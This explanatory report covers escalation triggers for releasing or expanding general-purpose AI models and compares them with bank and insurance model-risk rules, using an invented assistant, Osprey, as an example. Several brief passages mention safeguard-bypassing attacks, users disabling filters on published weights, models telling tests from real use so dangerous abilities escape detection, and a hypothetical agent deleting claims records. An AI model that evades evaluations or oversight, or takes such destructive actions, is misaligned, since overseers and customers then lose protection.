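# Escalation triggers for releasing or expanding highly capable general AI models

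## What is an escalation trigger, and what does it set off?

An escalation trigger is a stated feature, threshold or event that sends an AI model to deeper review, or to a more senior decision-maker, before its developer releases it or widens its use. Someone has to decide how much checking a new model needs and who can approve its release, and a trigger settles part of that in advance. The triggers in this report apply to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, from drafting letters to writing software, and which other companies can build into their own products.

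Banks use the same idea when they rate the risk of each of their statistical models to determine how closely reviewers examine it. AI developers usually write their triggers as "if-then commitments". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes a typical one: if a model can meaningfully help novices make biological, chemical or similar weapons, then the developer adds stronger security, limits on use and real-time monitoring.

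### The parts of a trigger

A trigger that people can act on has five parts: what they observe, the level that counts, who checks, what extra review follows and who must approve. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and also publishes models, has a simple scheme that illustrates most of these parts. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) explains that each model is scored from 1 to 5 on each of three things: its intended use, its capabilities and how autonomously it operates. The highest score becomes the model's rating, so a text-writing model (2 for capability) meant for a shop (1 for use) still rates 5 if it takes actions without the user's approval.

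The rating determines what happens next. At 1 or 2, the engineers write up their test results. At 3, they also document their safeguards, and the record is reviewed periodically. A 4 requires a detailed risk assessment and the approval of the head of the business unit. A 5 requires the same assessment and the approval of an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee.

Who checks the model is the part of a trigger that companies can most easily leave vague. If the team that built a model also measures and approves it, the trigger depends on that team's willingness to report bad news about its own work. Canada's bank and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), divides these roles in its *Guideline E-23*, in force from May 2027. One party develops a model, another reviews it independently, and an approver with authority over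 its use then considers the reviewer's findings.

An escalation trigger may set off only a small review. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it run quick, often automated tests at "trigger points" they define themselves, and the results can lead to a broader or full assessment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that developers disagree about what crossing a threshold should mean. Some treat it as a reason to stop release or development, while others require stricter safeguards at each successive threshold.

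### Five things a trigger can watch

| What the trigger watches | An invented example |
|---|---|
| The use | A customer wants the model to rank job applicants |
| The degree of human oversight | The model can make payments that no person confirms |
| The reach | The model passes ten million weekly users |
| The model's capability | In tests, the model finds and exploits unknown software flaws unaided |
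| A change or incident | Engineers connect the model to new tools, or a user reports serious harm |

These kinds of trigger differ in when they can be checked. A developer can measure capability before any customer uses the model. It often learns how the model is used only from what customers declare, and it can forecast the model's reach but can only count it later. An incident trigger fires after something has gone wrong or nearly gone wrong. A company that relies on one kind alone will lack information it needs for part of the model's life.

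Most real schemes combine several kinds of trigger. NVIDIA's covers use, autonomy and capability at the start, then adds a trigger for later changes. If a team moves a product from transport to defence, its use score rises from 3 to 4 and the head of the business unit must approve it before release. The European Commission's code suggests trigger points based on user access, computing power, stage of development and "affordances", which are roughly what the model's surroundings allow it to do, such as which tools it can reach. It also suggests triggers based on time, which fire even when nobody has noticed anything, though they seem crude beside the others. Companies that sign the code must update their report on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed.

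### Release and expansion happen in steps

Release begins when people outside the team that built a model can first use it, including staff elsewhere in the same company. Expansion is any later change that gives the model more users, uses, tools or permissions, or makes it more open. A common order is internal use, selected testers, paid access, free public access, tool use, fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) and published weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it on their own machines. Developers skip and reorder steps, but each step can have its own trigger. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends updating the main risk checks at every go/no-go decision on a major stage of development or deployment.

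*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places release options on a six-level scale from fully closed to fully open. In 2019 OpenAI deliberately moved along this scale by releasing its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, while studying possible harms. In 2022 Stability AI intended a similar staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion, with a hosted version before the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later. The leak expanded access without anyone deciding to expand it, so a trigger tied to that decision could not have taken effect.

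Internal use gets the least outside attention. When a public product goes wrong, outsiders notice and the company often responds. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited external oversight. An earlier primer, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), found that governance of such use "appears absent". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts the lack of outside reporting on internal use with medicine, where drug companies must submit trial protocols and results to the US regulator before and during testing. A trigger tied to public launch comes late, because staff may have been working with the model for months.

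Publishing the weights is the hardest step to reverse. A developer that hosts a model can monitor its use, limit the rate of requests and close accounts. Solaiman notes that once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can hardly track misuse, and users can more easily disable safety controls such as content filters. The review before this step has to assume that some users will disable them.

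A model's release step is a poor guide to how many people can use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release from access, which also depends on cost, skill and ease of use. In early 2025, anyone with the hardware could run Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, but the specialised chips it needed cost at least $200,000. A much smaller model derived from one by the Chinese company DeepSeek ran on a personal computer. A cheaper version or a friendlier interface can greatly widen a model's use, and a trigger that fires only on a new release will miss that change.

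### Risk before and after safeguards

An escalation trigger can be based on a model's inherent risk, which is the risk before accounting for safeguards, or its residual risk, which is the risk that remains after accounting for them. This choice can determine whether the trigger is ever activated.

Simkin and colleagues supply a formula for scoring a single hazard that makes the difference easy to see:

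risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency ranges from 1 to 4 and each of the other terms from 0.5 to 2. Higher is always worse, so a hazard that is hard to detect scores high on detectability. The maximum score is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

Suppose the developer of an invented general-purpose assistant, Osprey, assesses the hazard that it writes malicious code for criminals. The developer scores the frequency at 4, the first bracket at 3 and the second at 4, giving an inherent risk of 48. Engineers then add a filter that they believe will cut the frequency to 1, which lowers the residual risk to 12. The company sends any hazard above 30 to a safety committee. The committee will review this hazard if the rule uses inherent risk, but not if it uses residual risk. Yet the 12 depends entirely on the engineers' confidence in their filter, which the review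 was meant to test. If criminals learn to get round the filter often enough to raise the frequency to 3, the true residual risk is 36, which is above the threshold, but the committee will not have reviewed it.

Confidence in safeguards is often misplaced. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition in which participants submitted more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They warn that fragile safeguards can create "unjustified confidence" and so lead to releases that the evidence does not support.

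OSFI handles this by tying the rating, and with it the depth of review and the seniority of the approver, to inherent risk. It wants managers to see the residual risk too, but does not expect that figure to determine oversight. NVIDIA has a similar rule, under which the part of a self-driving car that recognises its surroundings keeps its rating of 3 even if it works perfectly. The one exception is that engineers can lower a rating by testing the model under defined conditions and then technically confining it to them, which might turn a 5 into a 4. This is reasonable, since a model confined to one narrow job can do less damage, but the restriction is itself a safeguard, and someone other than its builders should try to break it before the rating is lowered.

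Using inherent risk alone also has a drawback. NVIDIA's scheme rates every frontier model, meaning one more capable than any now in existence, at 5 because nobody can list what it might do. A committee that sees all of them is no longer distinguishing between them, and a developer with excellent safeguards waits as long as one with none. It is better to use inherent risk to decide how closely reviewers look, and residual risk, assessed once they have tested the safeguards, to decide whether the model may be released. Bengio and colleagues report that developers' own safety frameworks commonly follow this order, testing capabilities before safeguards and analysing the remaining risk afterwards.

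In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), once a developer has decided how much risk is tolerable, each level of capability implies a minimum level of measured protection. In the paper's fictional example, a model that scored 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, would require a specified level of security. A developer that could not reach the required level would have to pause development.

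### False alarms and misses

A false alarm occurs when a trigger fires and the review finds no unusual risk. A miss occurs when a model needed deeper review but no trigger fired. Lowering the trigger level reduces misses but increases false alarms. If a miss is 100 times as bad as having to do a review, and the review would reliably catch the problem, then escalating is worthwhile whenever the chance of real danger is above 1%. The inputs to this calculation are mostly guesses.

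It can be hard to tell afterwards which alarms were false. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers applied stronger safeguards in 2025 because early warnings had gone off or because the developers could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. If no harm followed, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may never have been dangerous. Missed dangers are even harder to count. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.

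Developers are less likely to miss a trigger if they test for the most a model could do, with as much effort as an attacker would use, as *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends. The European Commission's code adds a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later gains in capability and safeguards that users bypass. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave out such margins.

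Suppose Osprey's developer wants to give it to 800 of its own engineers. A capability trigger fires immediately, because Osprey solves 70% of a set of hacking exercises and the company's trigger level is 60%. Security reviewers spend three weeks investigating and find that solutions to many of the exercises were on the internet and so in the training data. On newly written exercises, Osprey solves only 35%. The trigger was a false alarm, but the company now has a better test. The committee still examines the filter, because the malicious-code hazard scored 48 before safeguards. Osprey then goes to the engineers, next to selected testers, and finally to paying customers.

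Before Osprey's free public release, a forecast of ten million weekly users sets off a reach trigger, and the reviewers ask for more staff to handle reports of harm. When the product team wants Osprey to send emails and make purchases, the request sets off an oversight trigger and goes to a senior manager, who agrees on condition that users confirm each payment.

A property-software firm with a single paid account then fine-tunes Osprey, describes the purpose as "document summaries", and uses the result to rank 400,000 rental applications in a year. Neither the developer's use trigger nor its reach trigger fires, because the first relies on the customer's description and the second counts accounts. More testing for hacking ability would not have helped. The developer finds out only when rejected tenants complain to a newspaper, which sets off an incident trigger and brings in the reviewers.

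A year later the company considers publishing Osprey's weights. The filter against malicious code has worked well, and the product team points to the residual score of 12. But anyone who downloads the model could run it without the filter, so the reviewers start again from 48.

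## How do bank rules decide which models get more review?

A bank may run hundreds of statistical models to estimate, for example, who will repay a loan or how much cash customers will withdraw next month. Reviewers cannot examine all of them closely, so supervisors expect each bank to rate its models and spend the most effort on the riskiest. Supervisors in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Singapore all ask for ratings that consider both how likely a model is to be wrong or misused and how serious the consequences would be. They differ over which consequences count, and especially over how much weight to give the effects on customers.

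### Exposure and purpose in the United States

SR 11-7, a letter issued by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in April 2011, was the main American guidance on model risk for 15 years. It linked a model's risk to its complexity, the uncertainty of its inputs, how widely it was used and the size of its possible impact. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced the letter with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, which it issued jointly with two other federal regulators. All three wanted banks to fit their effort more closely to their own risks.

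Under SR 26-2, a bank first works out a model's materiality, which depends on its exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, and a bank can often measure it, for example by the size of the loan portfolio the model covers. Purpose is a matter of judgement. A model that helps the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risks generally counts as riskier than one that does neither. Either high exposure or an important purpose is enough to justify more rigorous oversight.

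The bank also looks at weaknesses in the model itself: its complexity, its assumptions, the quality of its inputs and any gaps in the data. The Federal Reserve calls these weaknesses "inherent risk", but OSFI, the Canadian supervisor, uses that term for the whole risk before safeguards, including how much the model matters. OSFI calls the weaknesses alone "vulnerabilities", which is clearer.

The Federal Reserve asks banks to judge a model's vulnerability and materiality in light of each other, without a formula for combining them. A weak model may need little review if nobody relies on it, while a sound one may need a great deal if much of the balance sheet depends on it. Even a model that works exactly as its designers intended can carry high risk if staff use it for the wrong purpose.

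Models that a bank considers immaterial face much lighter requirements. The bank may only need to list them, monitor their performance and watch for conditions that would make them material. That last task amounts to an escalation trigger. Suppose an analyst builds a model to forecast visits to each branch so that managers can plan staff holidays. A year later, the team that decides which branches to close starts using the same forecasts. The model hasn't changed, but it now deserves a higher rating, and the bank will notice only if someone is tracking who uses it.

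Banks can sometimes use a model before reviewers have finished with it, even if it has a high rating. They generally validate a model, or check that it performs as expected, before its first use. But the Federal Reserve accepts that an urgent business need may require using it sooner. The bank should then tell the people involved about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. This exception is sensible for a bank facing a sudden change in the markets, but an AI developer copying it would need to define "urgent" tightly, because it would also feel an urgent need to release a model when a rival was about to launch one.

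The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, although smaller banks with many complex models may need it too. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices. The guidance does not cover generative AI, so American banks have to work out their own way of rating chatbots.

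### Models that fail together

The Federal Reserve asks banks to assess the combined risk of their models as well as the risk of each one, because a rating covers a single model and several models can share a fault. This includes looking for models that use one another's outputs or rely on the same data, methods or assumptions.

Suppose five models each have a 2% chance of failing badly in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail in the same year is 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion. If the models instead rely on a single forecast of house prices, and all fail when, and only when, that forecast is badly wrong, each still has a 2% chance of failing, but the chance that all five fail together is also 2%. A reviewer who looked at the models one at a time would give them the same ratings in both cases.

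A bank can spot the problem only if it knows what each model depends on. OSFI expects banks to record those dependencies in an inventory, along with each model's owner, reviewer, approved uses and known limitations.

General-purpose AI makes shared faults more likely. A bank might build five tools on Osprey, the invented assistant, and reasonably give each a low rating because of what it does, such as drafting letters or searching internal policies. One bad update to Osprey could still break all five at once. The bank could guard against this by rating Osprey itself and adding a trigger for deeper review once a set number of tools depend on it.

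### Canada's list of factors

OSFI's Guideline E-23, published in September 2025 and in force from 1 May 2027, gives banks more guidance. It applies to every federally regulated financial institution in Canada, including insurers and foreign bank branches, whereas the 2017 version applied only to deposit-taking institutions.

OSFI expects a rating to draw on both numbers and judgement. The quantitative factors are the importance, size and growth of the portfolio that the model covers, and the potential operational, security or financial impacts. The qualitative factors include:

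- the business use or purpose
- the model's complexity or level of autonomy
- the reliability of its data
- its impact on customers
- regulatory risk.

Autonomy and customer impact are notable additions because the Federal Reserve names neither as a factor. Growth is also a useful addition, since a lending model that covers a small portfolio today may cover a large one by next year. A bank that considers growth can arrange the deeper review before the portfolio expands.

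OSFI wants "clear, measurable criteria" for each dimension of risk but leaves banks to write them. This is hard because two criteria can both be clear and measurable yet rank the same models differently. For example, a bank could measure customer impact by the number of customers affected or by the worst thing that could happen to one of them. Suppose one model overcharges a million people by ten cents each, and another wrongly freezes the accounts of 50 people for a month. The first model ranks higher if the bank counts customers, but the second ranks higher if it looks at the worst case.

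Once a model has its rating, a good deal follows from it. OSFI lists what the rating should drive:

- how often, how widely and how intensively reviewers examine the model
- how much documentation the bank needs
- how senior the person or committee approving the model must be
- how closely staff monitor the model in use
- how soon the bank reassesses the rating.

The bank also uses the rating to decide whether to limit the model's use or add safeguards, and how much capital to set aside against possible losses. These decisions also depend on what the reviewers found and how much risk the bank is willing to accept.

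A new model's provisional rating influences how thoroughly reviewers examine it, and their examination is the bank's best chance of discovering that the rating was too low. OSFI lets the independent reviewer challenge the rating and then requires the approver to affirm it, but a team that underrates its own model may still get a review too shallow to reveal the error. It would be safer to have someone outside the team check the provisional rating before anyone decides how deep the review should go, and that check could take an hour.

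Exemptions raise the same concern. A bank may create a category for models with negligible risk and exempt them from most of the process if it has a robust way to approve and track the exemptions. Without tracking, an exemption granted to a harmless prototype could remain in place after the prototype becomes a product.

One of OSFI's smaller points, about models that come from elsewhere, carries over well to AI. A Canadian subsidiary cannot simply adopt its foreign parent's rating of a model. OSFI explained when it published the guideline that the parent's rating may not reflect the risk to the subsidiary. A model that handles 1% of the parent's lending might handle all of the subsidiary's. For the same reason, a company that buys access to a general-purpose model should not treat the developer's rating as its own.

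Some firms wanted lighter treatment for models that staff run outside the bank's normal operating systems, perhaps to produce a single figure. OSFI refused, and warned that such a model may need a higher rating than expected because the controls built into the normal systems may no longer provide protection. The same can apply to a new AI model that staff use before its launch, if its filters and monitoring tools are not yet in place.

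### Complexity in Britain, reliance in Singapore

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, took effect in the UK in May 2024. It applies to banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. These firms sort their models into tiers, which determine how rigorously and how often they validate and monitor each model.

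A model's tier depends on its materiality and complexity, according to *Model risk management*, a guide to the rules by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars. Materiality covers size, such as the amount of money exposed, as well as qualitative factors. On complexity, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects a model to be riskier if people find it difficult to explain in non-technical terms or cannot easily anticipate its output from its input. Poor or unstructured data and results that nobody can reproduce also add to the risk.

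This complexity test works well for separating a simple formula from an elaborate one, but it is much less useful for separating one large language model from another, since nearly all of them would count as complex. A bank with 30 tools built on such models would have to rank them by materiality.

Before a bank can rate its models, it also has to decide what counts as one, and British and American rules differ on this. The Federal Reserve excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority also excludes such software, but it asks firms to consider applying the relevant parts of its principles if the rules are complex and materially affect business decisions. A British bank that refuses loans using 4,000 hand-written rules would therefore have to consider reviewing that system as if it were a model,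 while an American bank could leave the same system off its list of models.

The British rules changed slightly in April 2026. The Prudential Regulation Authority (2026) clarified that firms do not have to meet the expectations in SS1/23 to get permission to use an internal capital model. The original text had already given newly approved firms 12 months to comply. Separately, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *LIAF01/26* (2026), a notice of minor amendments, extended the use of SS1/23 to the models these firms use for stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a severe recession or similar shock. Firms now assess how they manage those models against the same broad principles.

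Singapore, by contrast, has written rules specifically for AI. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its final guidelines on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*), including generative AI and AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. Firms have until October 2027 to meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems, and until October 2028 to meet those on controls over an AI system's life cycle (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*).

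MAS's November 2025 consultation draft had three dimensions: impact, complexity and reliance. A summary by the compliance consultancy Waystone, *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026), explains what each covers. Impact means effects on customers, operations and compliance. Complexity includes opaque models and data problems. Reliance concerns whether the firm depends on the AI for critical decisions or for what happens to its customers.

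Reliance on a model deserves its own dimension. Suppose two banks buy the same fraud detector. At one, an investigator treats its alerts as one clue among several, and at the other, an alert immediately blocks the customer's card. The detector is equally complex and makes the same mistakes at both banks, but at the second, each false alert stops a customer from using their card. A bank could capture some of this under OSFI's heading of autonomy, but not all of it, because a person may formally approve every decision and still depend entirely on the model's advice.

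Singapore's draft would have firms assess a model's materiality both before safeguards (inherent) and after them (residual), according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore*, a summary for lawyers and their clients. Canada's regulator, OSFI, bases the rating on inherent risk alone.

### Two models under two sets of rules

A hypothetical bank with $60 billion in assets has two models to rate. The loan scorer approves or rejects applications for small personal loans, and no employee reviews its decisions. It applies a simple formula to reliable data. About 90,000 people apply each year, and the loans total $150 million, or 0.25% of the bank's assets. The deposit forecaster predicts how much money customers will withdraw over the next 30 days. It covers $45 billion of deposits, depends on dozens of assumptions and helps the bank meet regulatory cash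 requirements. Treasury staff read each forecast and can overrule it.

The bank might score them as follows, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The factors come from the two supervisors, and the scores are invented.

| Rules | Factor | Loan scorer | Deposit forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Exposure | 1 | 3 |
| | Purpose | 2 | 3 |
| | Vulnerability | 1 | 3 |
| OSFI | Size and growth of portfolio | 1 | 3 |
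| | Operational, security or financial impact | 1 | 3 |
| | Business use | 2 | 3 |
| | Complexity or autonomy | 3 | 3 |
| | Reliability of data | 1 | 2 |
| | Customer impact | 3 | 1 |
| | Regulatory risk | 3 | 3 |

If the bank takes the highest score as the rating, as NVIDIA does, the deposit forecaster rates 3 under both sets of rules, while the loan scorer rates 2 under the American rules and 3 under the Canadian ones. The two models' average scores are also closer under the Canadian factors than the American ones. The loan scorer's average rises from 1.3 to 2.0, and the forecaster's falls from 3.0 to 2.6.

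The ratings differ because the two sets of rules treat the 90,000 applicants differently. Canadian reviewers would have to consider that the model can turn people down without human review, and that a biased formula could break the law. Under the American guidance, a wrongful refusal affects the rating mainly through its possible cost to the bank. A stricter American bank could reasonably score the loan scorer's purpose as 3, because the model helps manage credit risk. The two ratings would then match, but the American bank would be doing the extra review because of its possible losses on bad loans. Reviewers looking for those losses could easily overlook good applicants whom the model had refused.

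Canada's rules do not put customers first either. OSFI defines model risk as the risk of adverse financial impact, such as damage to reputation, and customer impact is one factor among many. A bank could also dilute customer impact by averaging its scores. Adding three more factors on which the loan scorer scored 1 would lower its average from 2.0 to 1.7, even though the model would still turn away the same people.

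### Banks mark their own work

All these supervisors leave the rating to the bank, which writes the criteria, scores the model and sets the cutoff between "medium" and "high". A high rating means more documentation, a longer review and a more senior approver, so the team that wants to launch a model has reason to want a low one.

The comments that firms and other interested parties sent to OSFI on its draft guideline show some of the resulting pressure. Commenters called the definition of a model too broad, but OSFI deliberately kept it broad. They also asked how often to review models, since some institutions have hundreds. OSFI declined to set a frequency and referred them back to the risk rating. Firms write such comments partly to win lighter rules, so the comments are weak evidence of what banks do day to day but better evidence of which parts of a rating system people will try to narrow.

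Commenters asked OSFI whether they could exclude low-risk uses of generative AI, such as having ChatGPT summarise documents or write marketing emails, from the requirements for high-risk models. OSFI granted no blanket exclusion and left each institution to set the rating according to how it uses the model. That is reasonable as long as the institution describes the use truthfully, unlike the invented property firm that ranked tenants with Osprey but called its use "document summaries".

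Others asked how far downstream they should trace a model's risks. OSFI responded by removing its explicit reference to downstream risks and letting institutions decide what is reasonable. This makes the guideline easier to follow, but it weakens the rating when a model's output passes through several people or teams before it affects anyone. For example, a score that one department produces to choose which customers get a brochure can pass through a second department to a third, which uses it to help decide who gets a loan.

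For models bought from suppliers, commenters wanted a grace period that would let them check updates after putting them into use, because they have limited control over when updates arrive. OSFI refused a general grace period but allowed exceptions for limited and specific uses. It also made no allowance for suppliers who withhold documentation, so the bank is responsible for getting enough of it. If a supplier's product contains another company's generative model, the bank's review should cover that model too. A small bank may struggle to get the information it needs from a large AI developer, and a cautious bank would treat missing documentation as a reason to raise the model's rating.

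The supervisors guard against lenient scoring in different ways. OSFI relies on the independent reviewer and the approver. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects firms to make a senior manager accountable for the whole framework, assess themselves against the principles at least once a year, and share the findings with the board. These arrangements make clear who should answer for a bad rating, but a board that sees only a summary may not learn that a particular model belongs in a higher tier.

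A bank can check its ratings more directly by giving a random sample of its low-rated models the full review that high-rated models get. If reviewers pick 20 and find serious faults in five, the bank is rating some risky models too low. If they find no serious faults in the low-rated models and few in the high-rated ones, the bank may be reviewing some models more than it needs to. An AI developer could do the same with releases that set off no trigger, which would give it some evidence of how many risky releases its triggers miss, a number it otherwise cannot count.

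## How do insurance rules weigh harm to customers, human involvement and scale?

An insurer keeps the money when its model turns down a valid claim, whereas a bank whose model turns down a good borrower loses the interest it would have earned. A rating based on losses to the company could therefore leave out the insurer's mistake entirely, at least until customers sue or a regulator imposes a fine.

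Insurance regulators are more likely to look for harm to customers, because many of the laws they enforce concern how customers are treated. American states check how insurers sell, price and pay out on policies, as well as whether they are financially sound. The states' AI guidance draws heavily on laws against unfair trade practices and unfair handling of claims. Canada is an exception, because OSFI's Guideline E-23 covers both insurers and banks and starts from financial loss.

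A regulator who looks only at customers will miss other dangers. Insurers use models to estimate how much money to set aside for future claims. Such a model isn't used to make decisions about individual customers, so it could score low on every consumer factor, yet if its estimate is far too low, the insurer may be unable to pay anyone. Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator, gave another example at an August 2026 meeting, according to minutes from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC, 2026). Staff can step in and correct a chatbot that misleads customers, but an insurer might never recover if an AI agent permanently deletes its claims records to free up storage space.

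### The NAIC's five factors

State insurance regulators write model rules together through the NAIC, and each state then decides whether to adopt them. In a model bulletin adopted in December 2023, NAIC (2023) expects every insurer to have a written programme for the AI it uses in regulated decisions, with controls in proportion to the risk to consumers. Insurers judge that risk by considering:

1. the nature of the decision that the AI makes, informs or supports
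2. the type and degree of potential harm to consumers
3. how far people are involved in the final decision
4. how transparent and explainable the outcome is to the consumer it affects
5. how much the insurer relies on data, predictive models and AI systems from third parties.

The wording on the nature of the decision is broad enough to cover a model that only informs an employee, so an insurer can't exclude a model from the programme just because an employee signs the letter.

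The NAIC defines the degree of potential harm narrowly, as the severity of "adverse economic impact", and counts only outcomes that break the standards insurance regulators enforce. A lawful price rise would not count, even if customers could not afford it. If an insurer wrongly delays approval for an operation, the patient may spend weeks in pain but suffer little economic loss. The NAIC also refers to the "type" of harm, which leaves room to consider pain or distress, but it offers no way to measure them.

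Human involvement is hard to rate because it is also a safeguard. An insurer that gives a model a low rating because staff check its work is assuming that the checks are effective. Any trigger based on residual risk has this weakness. But if the insurer ignored the checks altogether, a model that offers advice would rate as high as one that acts alone. NVIDIA's exception for technical restrictions suggests a compromise in which human involvement could lower the rating only if the software cannot issue a decision until a person has made one.

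The NAIC wants explanations that affected consumers can understand, not just data scientists. Large language models complicate this because they can recommend a denial and then write a clear, polite reason that has little to do with what produced the recommendation.

The last factor concerns reliance on suppliers rather than scale. None of the five factors refers to the number of customers, so an insurer could apply its own model to 500 people or five million without changing any of them. Reliance on suppliers matters for general-purpose AI because an insurer that builds a claims tool on Osprey, the invented assistant, depends on a model it did not train and may not be able to inspect. The NAIC suggests contracts that give insurers audit rights and oblige suppliers to cooperate with regulators, but only "where appropriate and available".

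The NAIC sets no weights or cutoffs, and the insurer carries out the assessment itself. By August 2024, 13 jurisdictions had adopted the bulletin (Gaul and Potesky, 2024, *What's In NYDFS Guidance On Use Of AI In Insurance*). By early 2026, 23 states and Washington, D.C., had adopted it (Mills, 2026, *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026*).

### What examiners asked insurers in 2026

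In 2026, 12 states piloted the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a set of standard questions for insurers. Most states chose one to ten insurers to take part, and two chose more, according to minutes from NAIC (2026). The NAIC later renamed the tool the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to make its purpose clearer. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) explains that the tool is a common way to gather evidence and does not rate or certify insurers or create new law.

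The chief executive of an AI supplier described the four parts of the pilot version on the insurance site Coverager. Exhibit A covered the number of AI systems in each part of the insurer's business, Exhibit B covered governance, Exhibit C covered details of the systems the insurer considered high-risk, and Exhibit D covered the data the systems used and where it came from. Regulators could start with Exhibit A and use the answers to decide whether to go further, so it worked as an escalation trigger for examiners. Insurers could avoid Exhibit C more easily because they set their own criteria for "high-risk".

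At the end of August, the NAIC introduced a revised draft that sorts AI by its role in a decision. "Support" means it provides information without suggesting what to do, "augmentation" means it advises a person who decides, and "automation" means no person is involved. A model that augments or automates decisions such as setting premiums or denying claims has a "direct consumer impact". Insurers with such models have to explain whether a person is involved, whether the volume of transactions is high, how they find and fix errors, and whether they cut staff when they introduced the system. The staffing question is useful because an insurer that says people review every denial will struggle to defend that answer if it has just dismissed half its reviewers.

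The same draft defines risk mainly in terms of the insurer's finances. Inherent risk is the risk of economic loss or inaccurate financial reporting before controls are applied, and materiality is the dollar amount that would change an examiner's view of the insurer's finances. The NAIC also removed its definition of the degree of potential harm to consumers. Insurers must still describe each model's impact on consumers, but the risk level they report could be misleading.

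A hypothetical health insurer, Larkfield, uses a model that wrongly denies 2,000 claims a year worth an average of $600, so it keeps $1.2 million that it owes its customers. Even if Larkfield later had to repay it all and pay a fine of twice that amount, the total cost would be $3.6 million. If its materiality threshold is $15 million, the definitions would allow Larkfield to report the model's financial impact as immaterial and its inherent risk as low.

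Examiners would do better to set a separate threshold for harm to customers, because Larkfield's figures show how weakly such harm can be linked to financial risk in any one year. In minutes from NAIC (2026), Gendron, a participant, argued that financial risk is "inextricably linked to potential consumer harm". That may be true over a long enough period, since an insurer that cheats its customers risks lawsuits and a bad reputation.

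### Europe considers customers and insurers

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) gives insurers two sets of criteria, one for customers and one for the insurer. EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI and adds no new requirements. It excludes systems that the EU's AI Act bans or classes as high-risk, including those that assess risk and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. It still covers many other uses, such as claims handling, fraud detection and the pricing of car insurance.

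An insurer first assesses each system's potential impact, with a simple assessment for minor systems and a fuller one for those likely to matter more. The criteria for customers include:

- the number of people affected, including vulnerable customers
- the scale of the data processing and the sensitivity of the data
- how autonomously the system can act
- whether customers deal with it directly or it does purely internal work
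- the possible harm to an individual, such as discrimination
- whether the insurance is compulsory or important for financial inclusion.

EIOPA lists business continuity, financial position, legal obligations and reputation as the criteria for impact on the insurer itself. The model that estimates future claims would score high on these criteria even though it makes no decisions about individual customers.

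EIOPA's inclusion of compulsory insurance is useful because it takes into account how badly people need what the model controls. A driver who cannot get car insurance may have to stop driving, while someone refused cover for a mobile phone can do without it. When reviewing a customer's proposed use, an AI developer could likewise ask whether people refused because of the model's output could go elsewhere.

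The insurer then chooses safeguards in proportion to the impact. If a use could seriously affect customers or the insurer's solvency, EIOPA expects thorough testing before and after release. It also lets insurers use one safeguard to make up for another. If nobody can fully explain how a system reads images or text, and there is no suitable alternative, the insurer can add human oversight or tighter control of the data. Human oversight works when a person can check the answer independently, for example by looking at the photograph of a damaged car. It works less well when the system produces a fraud score from hundreds of details without giving reasons, because the person has little to check.

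### Testing for discrimination in Colorado and New York

Colorado and New York go beyond listing discrimination as a factor and want insurers to test for it. A 2021 Colorado law, SB 21-169, bans insurers from using external consumer data, or models that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate against protected groups. External data includes credit scores, shopping habits, home ownership and education.

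The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) implements part of this law. It first applied to life insurers and has also covered car and health insurers since October 2025. Insurers must have a system for finding and correcting racial discrimination through quantitative tests that the state specifies, and the board or one of its committees must oversee it. They must also keep an inventory of their models and have an officer sign a yearly compliance report.

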